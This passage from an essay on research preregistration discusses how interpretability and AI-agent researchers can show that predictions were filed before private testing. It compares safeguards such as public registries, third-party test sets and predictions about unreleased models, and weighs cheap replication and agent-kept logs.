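A registration date shows when a plan was filed, but not what the researcher had already tried. Priboi and colleagues call the Swiss survey preregistered and disclose that they filed the plan during data collection. They filed it on 25 June 2024, the day before the survey closed. They may not have looked at any responses by then, but readers can at least compare the two dates. With a public model, readers often have no second date to compare. A researcher can ablate a head in GPT-2 small on Monday and file a prediction of the result on Tuesday, and the timestamp will be genuine.

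Logs can help show that this did not happen. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) reports that the team's first AI session about either of its two benchmarks began nine minutes after it created the first plan. The 1,504 earlier sessions were pilots on other subjects or unrelated work. But the logs and the plan's date come from the team's own computers. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) acknowledges that even careful timestamps can't rule out secret requests to a model outside the official experiment.

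Private testing does much less damage if the registered test uses fresh prompts. Even if a researcher secretly tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small to see which ones recall capitals, a head that did well only by luck has no advantage on new prompts. Readers therefore need evidence that the prompts were new.

Somebody else could write the prompts and withhold them until the researcher has filed the plan. That person could run the researcher's script once and publish the result, and would know how many scripts the researcher had submitted. However, the researcher can still practise on similar prompts. If the measure reflects a real effect unrelated to capitals, as in the earlier example of "Paris" and "Rome", it will work on the secret prompts too.

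Randomness could partly replace a third party. *TypedCSIP* (2026) used 18 random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in training. It derived them from the hash of an earlier public registration, so that nobody could suspect they were chosen to give good results. Because that hash was already known, someone could in principle have tried several ways of deriving seeds before registering one. An interpretability researcher could avoid this problem by registering a program that generates prompts from a number nobody knows yet, such as the result of next week's lottery.

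Predictions about an unreleased model offer the best protection, because an outsider cannot have tested it yet. The researcher does not need a registry if a dated preprint appears before the model does. Huang and colleagues recorded 11 predictions before collecting any data on the models concerned, and promised to report every result. Readers would have to trust them about the order of events only for models that were already public when the predictions appeared.

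This remedy is slow, and it works for interpretability only if the developer releases the weights or gives researchers access to the model's internals. Staff and early testers may also have seen the model already. A failed prediction would be hard to interpret, because a finding that is true of one model may not hold for its successor.

| Safeguard | Can outsiders check the date? | Does it prevent private testing? | Does it reveal abandoned predictions? |
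|---|---|---|---|
| Private commit | No | No | No |
| Published hash | Yes | No | No |
| Public registry | Yes | No | Yes, once they are public |
| Third party holds the test set | Yes, if that person keeps a record | On those prompts only | Yes, if that person reports every attempt |
| Prediction about an unreleased model | Yes, if published before release | Yes, except by insiders | Only if all predictions are public |

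A researcher can combine these safeguards, for instance by filing a plan in a public registry and asking a colleague to write the prompts. A private commit is enough for someone who mainly wants to avoid fooling themselves.

### Whether cheap experiments need registration

Horton and colleagues doubted that a one-dollar experiment was worth registering, and Vaccaro replied that registration matters more for cheap experiments. In Vaccaro's comparison, experiments on people leave researchers many choices but are expensive to repeat, while standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap but leave fewer choices because their tests are fixed. Experiments on AI agents are both cheap and flexible, so researchers can easily try many versions without disclosing them. Most ablation studies of small models are also cheap and flexible.

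Suppose each analysis costs a dollar and there is no real effect. A researcher who tries 100 independent analyses at the 5% level spends $100 and has a chance of

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

of finding at least one significant result to publish. A sceptic can repeat the published analysis on new prompts for a dollar, and the false finding will fail 95% of the time. On these figures, exposing a false result is 100 times cheaper than producing one, which supports Horton and colleagues.

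But a replication happens only if another person chooses to do it, usually for little credit, whereas a researcher may search through analyses in the course of ordinary work without meaning to. The effort is also a bigger obstacle than the money. Huang and colleagues spent only about $541 on model use to collect roughly 17,800 scored conversations, but anyone repeating their study would first have to understand it.

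Registration is also less of a burden when experiments are quick and inexpensive. A psychologist who finds something unexpected may need months and a new grant to test it on new participants. An interpretability researcher can explore freely, then write down one prediction and test it on new prompts the same afternoon. This favors a short registration at the end of a project over a long one at the start, when a researcher can learn more by trying things.

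### What AI agents change

AI agents make both unreported searches and replication easier. An agent can try thousands of analyses overnight, and its user may see only the best. Another agent can rerun a published study, as an agent built by Bai and colleagues did. If journals or readers routinely used agents to repeat new findings on fresh prompts, many false results would soon be caught, and registration would matter less for work on public models. There is little sign yet that they do.

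Researchers lose count of their pilot runs, which makes the runs hard to disclose. Agents could also solve this problem, because they can record every command they run, including those that lead nowhere. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) observes that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it influenced, and argues for a short record kept during the work. Such a record would be more convincing if someone other than the researcher held it. AI companies could sign and date their agents' logs, although a researcher could still run experiments from another account or machine.

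Agents that draft the plans should reduce the paperwork that worried the Swiss researchers, but readers may face more registrations than they can check. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports 137 registered entries, 107 of which state a prediction, for a single study of probes that detect harmful requests. *Hearsay* (2026) registered 59 predictions for its later experiments alone. Waldron and Allen noted in 2022 that people who evaluate papers do not often consult the original registrations. An agent could do the tedious work of comparing a long plan with a finished paper if the plan is public and specific enough to check.
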